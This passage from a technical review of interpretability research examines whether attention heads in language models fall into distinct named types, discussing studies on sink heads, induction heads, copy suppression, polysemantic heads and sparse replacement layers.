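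MAPS uses only the OV circuit and single tokens, so it can't identify a previous-token head or a sink head. Context can also change what a head does. In Llama-3.1 8B, the MAPS score for giving a word's last letter correlated at 0.67 with the heads' actual outputs when each head could attend only to the word, but at 0.36 when it could attend to the surrounding text.

### A continuous space instead of a list

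Cho and colleagues propose to replace lists of types with a space in which every head has a position. They start by splitting the QK circuit into separate parts:

W_QᵀW_K = Σ λᵢ qᵢ kᵢᵀ.

Each pair of directions raises the attention score between two tokens when the reading token's vector points along qᵢ and the other token's vector points along kᵢ. The size of the increase depends on λᵢ. The OV circuit splits in the same way, into directions it reads from and directions it writes to. These directions are called singular vectors.

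This allows one head to have several descriptions. In head 25 of layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, one pair matches words about festivals with months, holidays and seasonal events, so that a later "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween". Another pair in the same head responds to phrases about places, such as "from" followed by a location. When Cho and colleagues set λᵢ to zero for the festival pair, the attention linked to festivals weakened. This is better evidence of what the pair does than its description, because the automatic method that generates the descriptions can also produce plausible ones for random directions.

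The embedding places each head using only q₁ and k₁, the strongest pair in its QK circuit, and their negatives, so it leaves out the head's other QK pairs and its whole OV circuit. A name mover and a copy of it with the opposite output would therefore occupy the same point.

The embedding is so far weak even as a summary of attention. Heads that are closer together in the embedding tend to have more similar attention, but Cho and colleagues call the correlation slight. They stress that it is statistically significant, but the model's 512 heads form 130,816 pairs, and with that many, even a correlation of 0.01 would be significant in an ordinary test. They suggest that heads in different layers may be hard to compare because their inputs are not aligned.

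Placing heads in a continuous space also doesn't show that they form a continuum, because they could still fall into separate groups there, as plants and animals could in a space of body measurements. The embedding usefully avoids choosing boundaries in advance, but someone would still have to test whether the space contains gaps.

### What the label "sink head" leaves out

Although the first token gets most of a sink head's attention, it may contribute little to the head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) measures each token's contribution as its attention weight times the length of its value vector, W_V xⱼ. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's value vector is much shorter than the others, which are all nearly the same length.

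An invented head shows why this matters.

| Token read | Attention | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Current | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| All others together | 0.05 | 1.00 | at most 0.05 |

By the usual definition this is a sink head, although the current token supplies most of its output. The rule in Mudarisov and colleagues' study would class it as a retriever if the same held across most positions and texts:

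- In a **retriever** head, the current token usually makes the largest contribution.
- In a **mixer** head, the first token does.
- In a **reset** head, some other token does.

The rule has no adjustable cutoff, but it does require three groups. These are the counts on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages:

| Model | Retriever | Mixer | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 67 | 204 | 753 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57 | 307 | 148 |
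| Mistral-7B | 61 | 421 | 542 |
| Gemma-2B | 21 | 51 | 72 |
| Gemma-7B | 77 | 227 | 144 |

The label "sink head" covers at least two situations. In some heads, the first token receives most of the attention, but another token contributes most to the output. In mixers, the first token receives so much attention that it contributes the most despite its short value vector. Its contribution can change the direction of the head's output, because it often points partly against the contributions of the other tokens.

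The new names have changed meaning between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, a reset head was one in which the first token dominated or attention spread widely, and a mixer was an intermediate case. Under the current rule, a mixer is a head in which the first token dominates.

The three groups also add little to simpler measures for predicting the effects of interventions. In the earlier version, Mudarisov and colleagues removed heads from three models, using the groups to choose which to keep. This damaged the models less than removing heads at random, but it was not consistently better than ranking heads by a single number, such as their attention to the last token or how widely their attention spreads.

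A single head can distort even a comparison with random removal. Removing one first-layer head in Gemma-7B increases the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 79.78, while removing any other single head increases it by at most 1.68. Any random selection that includes this head will therefore greatly increase the loss, whichever other heads are removed. The same head makes the mean effect of removing a reset head in Gemma-7B large, although the median is close to zero.

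### Grouping heads by how they develop

The best agreement between named types and an independent measurement comes from a transformer with only 16 heads, in two layers without MLPs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked how complex each head became during training. The **refined local learning coefficient** estimates how precisely a head's weights must be set to keep the model's loss low. The researchers make many small random changes to one head's weights, leave the rest of the model alone, and calculate

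λ̂ = nβ × (average loss after the changes − original loss).

Here n is the number of text samples, and β controls how strongly the procedure favours changes that do little harm. A simple head can be changed in many ways with little harm, so it gets a low value. Repeating this measurement at points throughout training produces a curve for each head, and k-means groups the curves.

The researchers had also classified the heads by hand, using their attention and the predictions that suffered most without them:

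| Type | Heads in layer 0 | Heads in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.1, 0.4 | none |
| Current-token | 0.5 | none |
| Induction | none | 1.6, 1.7 |
| Multigram | 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

The clusters of curves match these types. This is much better evidence than the earlier agreement between features and clusters in protein models, because the curves contain no attention patterns or induction scores. Depth doesn't explain the match either, since randomly shuffling the type labels within each layer would reproduce the same grouping only about once in 4,700 tries.

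The "multigram" type is less convincing than the others. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, and the researchers gave this label to every head that did not fit another type. The 11 heads include one that closes brackets. Bracket-like patterns explain 98 percent of the predictions that worsen most when head 1.5 is removed, but only 23 percent for head 0.7, which has the same sub-label. The group's curves may be alike because these heads all memorise many sequences, which is a broader similarity than a shared function.

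The two induction heads are not interchangeable. They had almost equal coefficients on general text at the end of training, but on computer code head 1.6 had a clearly higher one. Ablation supported this difference, as removing 1.6 did more harm to performance on repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. Clustering on code alone might therefore have separated the heads, even though they belong together on general text.

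Wang and colleagues also tracked the damage from ablating each head throughout training. These curves clearly distinguished the previous-token heads, the current-token head and induction head 1.7, but distinguished head 1.6 less clearly. Head 0.0's curve also differed from those of the other multigram heads for much of training. Two measures of causal importance can therefore give different results for individual heads even when they give the same main groups.

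### A map of tokens, not heads

Some of the same researchers later mapped this model in a different way. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, measured how each head affects the prediction of particular tokens. Their measure, the **susceptibility**, again comes from small random changes to a head's weights. For head C and next token y after context x, it is

χ = −Cov(change in overall loss, loss on y − overall loss).

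The susceptibility is negative if the changes that harm the model overall do even more harm to its prediction of y. A negative value suggests that the head supports that prediction, and a positive value suggests that the head works against it.

Each token in its context gets 16 numbers, one per head, and UMAP uses these to place the token as a point on a map. A cluster is therefore a group of predictions that rely on the heads in similar ways. The researchers coloured the points by eight hand-defined patterns, including word starts, word ends, numbers, spacing and induction. At the end of training, the colours form bands along a long, thin shape. UMAP did not use the patterns, so the bands show that the patterns relate to how the model works, but the choice of which eight patterns to colour still influences which bands a viewer notices.

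One axis accounts for 95.19 percent of the variation in the 16 numbers, down from 98.81 percent early in training. Along this axis, all the heads change together, from broadly supporting a token to broadly opposing it. Any differences between types of head must appear mainly in the remaining variation, roughly 5 percent.

Some differences do appear on the second axis, which runs from induction patterns to word endings. In earlier work that analysed each layer separately, the second axis depended strongly on the previous-token, current-token and induction heads (0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 in layer 0, and 1.6 and 1.7 in layer 1). Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction mechanism formed, this axis's share of the variation among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent. So the measurement does recover a named group of cooperating heads, but the group accounts for only a small part of the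 variation, most of which is common to all the heads.

The map also showed an unexpected group of spacing tokens sticking out from the main shape, which the researchers call the "spacing fin". These tokens follow other spaces or line breaks, and those further out tend to follow longer runs. The average susceptibilities also change with run length, so the fin is not just an artefact of UMAP. The researchers think the model has learned to count spaces.

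A fixed list of categories would have missed the fin, because the division it shows falls within a single category, "spacing". However, the fin has not led to a new type of head. The researchers don't know how the counting works, and it may involve many heads. They also warn that their tokenizer leaves many spaces as separate tokens, which probably makes the fin more prominent.

### Replacing a head with a fixed pattern

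A more direct causal test is to replace a head's attention and see whether the model still works. Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, looks for heads whose average attention depends only on the distance between tokens. For example, such a head might always give 0.8 of its attention to the preceding token and 0.2 to the current one.

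Let R be a head's table of average attention and π an operation that shifts every position by the same amount, with the last positions wrapping round to the start. If attention depends only on distance, it makes no difference whether the shift comes before or after R, so the **commutator** πR − Rπ is zero. Thornton averages the size of the commutator over many shifts and divides by the value for a random matrix. Scores below 0.5 count as positional and scores above 0.9 as content-based. The paper describes the division as "binary and clean", with few heads in between, but its own counts give a different impression:

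| Model | Positional | Mixed | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 5 | 8 | 59 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 13 | 124 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4 | 23 | 357 |
| GPT-2 Large | 11 | 53 | 656 |

Mixed heads are a small share of the total, but they outnumber positional heads in every model, by almost five to one in GPT-2 Large. This is despite the mixed range of scores being narrower (0.4 wide, against 0.5). If the heads split cleanly into two groups, the mixed range would hold fewer heads than the range on either side. The counts fit one large group with a tail of increasingly positional heads at least as well as they fit two groups, although a few heads with very low scores could still form a small separate peak.

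The positional group also changes with the texts used to compute the averages. Five settings gave 7, 3, 5, 5 and 4 positional heads in GPT-2 small. Thornton attributes the changes mainly to two heads close to the cutoff, but removing both from the group of 7 would leave 5, and two settings gave fewer than that. Head 0.1 is the only one identified as positional in every setting.

Thornton replaced the attention of every positional head with a fixed pattern that has one weight for each distance, and the replacement works well. The figures below give the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, divided by the original model's, so 1.025 means 2.5 percent worse.

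| Change | DistilGPT-2 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional heads get a fixed pattern by distance | 1.017 | 1.025 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Content heads get even attention | 1.444 | 1.889 | 1.015 | 1.054 |
| Content heads get their own average attention | 1.015 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.001 |

The third row shows that a fixed pattern works just as well for the content heads Thornton tested, provided it is the head's own average. This undermines the division into two types that the first two rows seem to confirm, at least in the smaller models. Thornton acknowledges that these content heads are replaceable. The positional heads differ in that their fixed pattern is simpler. It needs 64 numbers for 64 positions, while a full table of attention to current and earlier tokens needs 2,080.

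Sink heads may explain the result. A head that always attends to the first token fails the commutator test badly, because a shift moves that token to another position, so it would count as a content head even though it ignores content. For the control, Thornton chose the content heads with the highest scores. If many of these were sink heads, that would explain both control results. Their average attention would closely match their attention on any one text, and spreading their attention evenly would make their output much larger than usual, as it probably did with the vertical heads in BERT-large.

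Ablating a head in GPT-2 small also had a similar effect in the two classes, increasing perplexity by just under 3 percent on average in each. The commutator score therefore helps identify which heads can take a simple fixed pattern, but a head's class is not much help in predicting the damage from removing it.

### Positional heads that match repeated words

Thornton identifies six of the seven positional heads in GPT-2 small as 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 4.7 and 4.11. Some fit their attention-based labels well. Head 4.11 is the strongest previous-token head, and heads 0.3 and 4.7 attend mainly to their own position. For these three heads, the attention patterns and the commutator test are consistent with each other, and for head 4.7 the weights are consistent with both.

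Heads 0.1 and 0.5 fit less well. Yamagiwa and colleagues label both as duplicate-token heads, which look for earlier copies of a word, so their attention should depend on the words in the text rather than on fixed positions. Head 0.1 is also one of their identity heads, which suggests an explanation. If such a head attends to the current token whenever there is no earlier copy, its average attention will look positional on any text with few repetitions.

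A fixed pattern would remove this ability to find copies. Thornton measured the effect on six texts, where occasionally failing to match a repeated word may barely change the average. The sentences about Mary and John would be a harder test, because the original explanation of how GPT-2 small completes them depends on head 0.1 detecting the repeated name.

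## Does a named head do one thing on ordinary text?

A named head usually does more on ordinary text than its name describes. Researchers identify most named heads using narrow inputs, such as sentences about Mary and John or repeated random tokens. On a broad sample of text, some of these heads have several unrelated behaviours, and others have a single behaviour that is more general than their name.

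Much of the evidence comes from HeadVis, a tool that Anthropic built to examine how an attention head behaves across a large dataset. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, apply it to four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's language models. The tool collects the texts in which a head attends most strongly and breaks down individual attention scores into features. If learned features f approximately reproduce the vectors at the reading position i and at the position j that it reads, so that xᵢ ≈ Σ aₘ fₘ and xⱼ ≈ Σ bₙ fₙ, then

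score ≈ Σ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K fₙ),

with one term for each pair of features. The largest terms show which property of the reading token matched which property of the token it reads. A similar breakdown of the OV circuit shows what the head writes. The method can't show everything, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. A head may attend to a position only because every other position scored lower, and the breakdown of a single score would not reveal this.

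### A head with three jobs

One of the four heads got its name from a study of line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Haiku knows where to end a line in text with a fixed width. The model has to count the characters since the last line break and compare the total with the length of earlier lines. A "line width" head in an early layer helps by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, Luger and colleagues found that it has three behaviours:

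- **Line breaks:** it attends from a line break to an earlier one, as the name suggests.
- **Years:** the model receives 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Long words:** it attends from a later piece of a word to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

Handling years and long words could be a single job, joining the pieces of a split item. To check, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head wrote the most and applied PCA separately to its query, key and output vectors. The three behaviours formed separate clusters each time. The points were coloured using hand-written rules, which PCA did not use. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, although they treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, not a test.

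Their description of the years behaviour was still incomplete. When they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature breakdown had shown.

Clustering heads by average attention would probably put this one among the local heads, since two of its behaviours link neighbouring tokens. That label would fit those two behaviours but wouldn't cover what the head does with line breaks.

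Polysemantic heads, which do more than one kind of thing, seem to be common. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the ten learned features most closely associated with each head in GPT-2 small. Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related features, so they estimate that about 90 percent of heads do at least two different things. They checked one case without using features, and found that removing head 10.2 did more damage than removing any other head in layer 10, both to copying digits from earlier in the text and to completing web addresses.

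The 90 percent figure depends on which features people count as related. If a head's ten features respond to ten different topics, one researcher might call it polysemantic and another a general topic head. The estimate is less useful for counting a typical head's functions than for showing that single-purpose labels are often too narrow.

### One general job under a narrow name

The "answer selection" head may have a single job that is broader than its name suggests. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found a small group of heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the right option and help copy its letter. In their account, the model marks the right option with a "correct answer" feature, and these heads attend to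 the option that carries it. They tested this by weakening the feature on the right option and strengthening it on a wrong one.

Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on general text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples with the strongest attention. Such questions are rare, so a head that handles only them is unlikely. The head's query, key and output vectors formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters like those of the line width head.

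The feature breakdowns suggest that in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, the head attended to something the model had marked as relevant and copied it. The features differed each time. However, the head's key weights map the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, even though these features are almost at right angles in the residual stream. This is better evidence for a single behaviour than the cloud in the PCA plot, because separate behaviours could overlap in the few dimensions the plot shows.

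Luger and colleagues think the head probably does one thing, but they are not fully convinced because they have examined only a few examples and lack a description precise enough to test on the rest. "Copies relevant content" could fit almost anything a head copies, so it is hard to see what would count against it.

*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, an online analysis of Llama 3 models, compares the heads that contribute most to the answer when the options come before the question and when they come after it. In three combinations of model and question type with at least 90 percent accuracy, the two sets of heads are nearly identical. When the options come first, the model can't mark the correct one while processing them, because it hasn't processed the question yet. The overlap therefore suggests that the heads don't rely solely on a "correct answer" mark, at least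 in Llama. But the same heads could also use different mechanisms for the two orders, which this comparison cannot rule out.

### From negative name mover to copy suppression

Researchers have tested a broader description much more thoroughly for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the right name in sentences about Mary and John. It seems odd for a model to learn a head that opposes the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain it with a behaviour that appears throughout ordinary text:

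1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the right answer is always a name that has already occurred, so a head that suppresses the right answer looks the same as a head that suppresses repetition. Telling them apart requires testing them on other text.

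McDougall and colleagues found evidence in the weights for each half of the mechanism. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten whose scores fall most. For 95.7 percent, the head attends most strongly to a token when the model is predicting that same token. They also sampled from the 5 percent of predictions in web text where the head helped most, and 80 percent of the samples met their criteria for copy suppression.

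They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. At each position, the head could use only the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and each of those tokens could only lower its own score. If D is the average KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of an altered model, then

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head averaged out).

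For example, if averaging out the head's direct effect gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, the explanation would cover 77 percent of the effect; the measured figure was 76.9 percent. Restricting only which tokens the head could use preserved 95.2 percent of its effect, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1 percent, so most of the unexplained part seems to lie in what the head writes.

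This is much better support than most labels have, but the explanation is incomplete, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge. The test keeps the head's own attention weights for the permitted tokens, so it does not explain how strongly the head will suppress a word in a given context.

The broader account also connects several labels for the same head. On repeated random tokens, earlier induction heads predict the next token correctly. Head 10.7 then attends to that token's previous occurrence, which is the position that counts toward an induction score. This is probably why Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this head, a negative name mover, also scores highly for induction. It attends where an induction head would, but has the opposite effect on the output. McDougall and colleagues report that it has the highest score of any head in the model for both copy suppression and "anti-induction".

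Copy suppression also changes the explanation of the backup heads. When researchers remove the name movers, fewer components predict "Mary", so the two negative heads have less to suppress. In McDougall and colleagues' experiment, this reduced suppression accounted for 39 percent of the model's recovery, which had looked like other heads taking over.

McDougall and colleagues could only speculate about why such heads form. They suggested, among other things, that models first learn to copy too readily and then learn to suppress the copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a similar sequence in Pythia, a family of models with versions saved throughout training. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 31.7 percent of their test sentences, worse than guessing, while a set of heads copied the repeated name. The head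 that later suppresses that name gave it less than 1 percent of its attention at this stage. Putting the suppressing head's trained weights into early versions of three models produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that full training brings.

The order of events supports the suggestion. But the Pythia head may not be the same type as head 10.7, because it lowers the score of the wrong name, while head 10.7 lowers the score of the right one. Both heads could be suppressing whatever earlier heads copied, but the Pythia evidence again comes from one narrow task.

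### A head that researchers can partly predict

Luger and colleagues had less success with a middle-layer head that attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one text, it attended from the Knicks, a basketball team, to the player Jason Kidd, but not from the Nets, the team he is better known for. This suggested that the head links items that don't belong together.

They tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The weights help explain why. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction). After the head's query and key weights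 transform them, the average is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities. The researchers call this **same-set suppression**.

The researchers could not reliably identify the behaviour on ordinary text, even though the head had a near-perfect test score that would have supported a clear label. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out.

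The attention pattern alone can be hard to interpret. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the suppression head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had written features about Zambia at that position. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. This is well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries can explain only part of the attention.

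Any method that sorts heads by the tokens they attend to has the same difficulty, because a head may be responding to information that another head has moved to a token's position. The label "same-set suppression" also describes only where the head attends, not what it writes.

### Induction without an exact match

Induction heads are more clearly defined than most named heads, but their behaviour on ordinary text is also more varied than the standard test suggests. HeadVis's induction score is the prefix-matching score measured on ordinary text instead of random tokens. In Haiku, early heads with high scores often copy literally, while middle-layer heads also match words that are only similar, which Luger and colleagues call **fuzzy induction**.

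One such head matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, which raises the line break's score as the next token. The same head also matches identical words, for example by attending from a second "I'm" to the word that followed the first. Other heads match translations, opposites, relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

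The score misses fuzzy matches because it requires the same token to occur twice. "Gleam" has not occurred before, so the head's attention to the line break adds nothing to its score. This limitation matters more now that the tool has spread. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that their website, Neuronpedia, offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Users can rank a model's heads by induction score to look for induction heads, but the ranking will favour heads that copy literally.

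### Long prefixes and repeated matches

Heads that do require exact matches can differ in how many matching tokens they need. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. To find out why a model would need both, Kissane and colleagues used repeated random tokens and varied how many tokens before the target matched. With one matching token, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7, while head 5.1 scored below 0.3. With two or more, head 5.1 rose above 0.7.

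Kissane and colleagues also found the difference in natural text. They took passages with long matches and changed one word so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. They call head 5.1 a long-prefix induction head and say head 5.5 mainly performs short-prefix induction.

This probably explains why head 5.1 ranked first for induction on random tokens but was not part of Wang and colleagues' explanation of the sentences about Mary and John. When a long random sequence repeats, nearly every position follows a long match, which favours head 5.1. In the sentence about the store, the first "John" follows "and" while the second follows a comma, so the match is only one token long, which favours the other head.

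Heads also differ in what they do when there are several matches. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, a phrase from Shakespeare repeated seven times. They studied a group of induction heads in layer 15 with similar attention patterns:

| Head in layer 15 | Where it attends among the repetitions |
|---|---|
| 1 | mostly the latest |
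| 4 | all of them, roughly equally |
| 6 | mostly the first |
| 7 | all of them, including words near the match |

When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each occurring three times. Most of the heads preferred matches from the same version. Head 7 at first attended to all versions equally and later favoured the matching one. Saanum and Schulz suggest this change may involve learning from prediction errors.

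Long-prefix matching seems to explain much of this more simply. Scrambling changes which words precede a match, so a head that compares several words would not respond to the scrambled copy, even with no error signal involved. A preference for early or recent positions could explain the difference between heads 1 and 6. The study tested variations of one phrase in one model, so it shows that such differences exist but not how common each is.

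### Subtypes or points on a scale?

Both heads in GPT-2 small score higher as the match gets longer and differ mainly in how abruptly the score rises, so the long-prefix result is weak evidence for two subtypes. Two heads are also too few to show whether others would fall between them. Kissane and colleagues note that an earlier study found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model, so the split doesn't occur in every model.

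Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) make a better case for subtypes in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They distinguish **token induction heads**, which copy one token at a time, from **concept induction heads**, which copy the meaning of a whole word. To find these heads, they used repeated text in which a model could predict what came next by copying. They scrambled the first copy so that copying no longer worked, then restored one head's output from the run on the intact text.

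- The token score is the increase in the probability of the next random token.
- The concept score is the increase in the probability of the second token of a word, measured by restoring the head's output before the first token. A head that raises it must be carrying information about more than the next token.

The two scores were not correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Removing the top concept heads from Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and at giving synonyms and opposites, but not at copying nonsense. Removing the top token heads impaired the copying but not the other tasks. Without its top 32 token heads, the model paraphrased a passage that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3-8B, with its token heads removed, rewrote a loop in code as a shorter expression with the same result.

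These experiments show that two kinds of copying can fail separately, but they don't show that the heads fall into two distinct groups. Feucht and colleagues removed heads from the top of each ranking, and comparing extremes would reveal a difference even if many heads lay in between. Some heads do both kinds of copying. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7B ranks third for token copying but also attends fairly strongly to the ends of words, where concept heads attend. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the best concept heads had high token scores earlier in training. The results from Pythia were less clear in both respects.

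The lack of correlation also counts against a single scale from literal to conceptual copying, because heads that were better at one would tend to be worse at the other. It fits better with several separate scales: how many tokens must match, how similar they must be, which of several matches the head prefers, and how much it copies at once. A head can have almost any combination of these, and a label like "long-prefix" or "concept" describes only one end of one scale. Finding out whether certain combinations are common enough to count as subtypes would require measuring all four on the same large set of heads.

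### What a narrow label can still do

Kamath and colleagues state that they name heads for their role in the prompt under study, and do not expect the heads to have only that role elsewhere. On this reading, "answer selection head" correctly describes a head's role in a multiple-choice prompt, but the label does not imply that the head behaves the same way in a poem.

A narrow description can also be useful. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) adapts a language model to a new task by learning how much to strengthen or weaken each head. Training greatly strengthened head 14.11 for detecting fraudulent web addresses but not for the other tasks. At the end of each input in that task, the head attends only to the tokens for "Phishing". On other datasets, its attention has no clear pattern. "Phishing head" would describe its general behavior poorly, but an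 engineer could still use the label to decide which head to adjust for this task.

Some evidence also suggests that heads found on narrow tasks stand out more generally. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, calculate what each head typically writes for each token across a whole corpus, then rank heads by how far their output in particular contexts departs from this. Heads that earlier studies had linked to in-context learning tend to rank near the top, even though the ranking does not rely on a chosen task. The ranking also includes heads that track position or content, so it is better evidence that the named heads are unusual than that their names are accurate.

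The copying half of the original definition of induction heads holds up well. The rhyme head departs from the definition only in its QK circuit, which matches sounds instead of tokens. Its OV circuit copies what it finds, just as a literal induction head's would. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides separate evidence that the copying half matters. Its method for finding the training texts that cause induction heads to form worked less well with only a prefix-matching score than with a measure of the whole head.

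Other uses of the name instead relax the requirement that the head copy the word it attends to. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) looks for heads that attend to one word in a grammatically linked pair and raise the score of the other. Unlike the rhyme head, these heads don't copy the word they attend to.

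## Do smaller units or learned features avoid the problem?

Smaller units solve only part of the problem. They can separate jobs that a single head combines, such as the line width head's three jobs, but researchers still choose how many units to train and what form each can take. Those choices affect which units result, much as the number of clusters affects the result of k-means.

### Many units in one layer of heads

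An attention head can perform several functions, some of them shared with other heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this **attention superposition**, after the superposition of concepts across neurons. They hypothesize that an attention layer performs many small operations, each attending between certain kinds of token and moving one piece of information. If a layer has more operations than heads, some heads must take part in several operations.

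Some evidence that a single attention head can perform several operations comes from successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Earlier researchers found that these heads also complete acronyms and compare numbers. He et al. also cite an artificial example in which five known operations share two heads. The example shows that attention superposition is possible, but not how common it is. If it is common, anyone who clusters whole heads is grouping mixtures of operations.

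He and colleagues try to separate the operations with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), a trained replacement for a whole attention layer:

1. Build a layer with thousands of small heads, here called units. Each unit's OV circuit reads a single number from each position and writes along a single direction.
2. Calculate each unit's activation at position i as zᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is its attention to position j and vⱼ is the number it reads there.
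3. Let groups of 64 or 128 units share a QK circuit, which keeps the layer small enough to train.
4. At each position, keep only the units with the highest activations and set the rest to zero.
5. Train the layer to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
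| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Units kept at each position | 64 | 128 |

The trained replacement layers contain units that behave like induction heads, name movers, copy suppression heads, successor heads and sink heads. He et al. searched for these units by using tasks linked to the known types and tracing which units affected the answer. The match therefore shows that the replacement preserves these behaviours, but not that sorting the units without those tasks would produce the same types.

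Many units are much narrower than the named types. One performs induction only for the word "you", and others for the token "ve", last names or Italian text. The "you" unit draws almost equally on two of Pythia's original heads, both of which perform induction.

The design makes some of this narrowness inevitable. An ordinary head in Pythia can write in 64 dimensions, enough to copy many words, while a Lorsa unit can write in only one. A general rule such as "copy whatever followed this word last time" therefore has to appear as many units. The resulting list is more detailed, but it no longer shows directly that these units follow one rule, which was the reason for naming induction heads.

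Units divide the work less predictably in arithmetic. When Llama processes "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in a similar way. Even these units are hard to describe with one rule. One of them responds to addition problems whose second number ends in 2, but to multiplication problems whose second number is 2 or 12.

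He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads each unit in Pythia draws on by counting the heads needed to account for 90 percent of its output. In their detailed count, about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. They write in the main text that about a quarter of units are spread over several heads, which matches the detailed count only if "several" means at least three. A label attached to one head would therefore leave out part of what many units do.

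The units are still not fully separate, because units in the same group share a QK circuit. He et al. tried smaller QK circuits, but the replacement became much less accurate. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examine the QK circuit's singular vectors, the paired directions that Cho et al. used to describe heads. They trained a toy model in which one head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, and every pair lined up with its own pair of singular vectors.

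Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, so they can match a head's features only if those features are nearly at right angles too. The toy model learned such features. It was also an easier case than a real head might be, because each pair had a different target strength. If two pairs had equal strength, many different sets of singular vectors would fit the weights equally well.

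### Communities of neurons

Neurons have boundaries that the architecture fixes, so nobody has to train a replacement to find them. The difficulty is knowing which ones work together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, group neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without first deciding what the groups should do:

1. For each of ten million prompts, estimate how much every neuron influences the predicted next token. The score is the neuron's activation times the rate at which the prediction's log probability changes with it, ignoring the sign. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
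2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use the Leiden algorithm to divide this network into closely linked groups, called communities. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.
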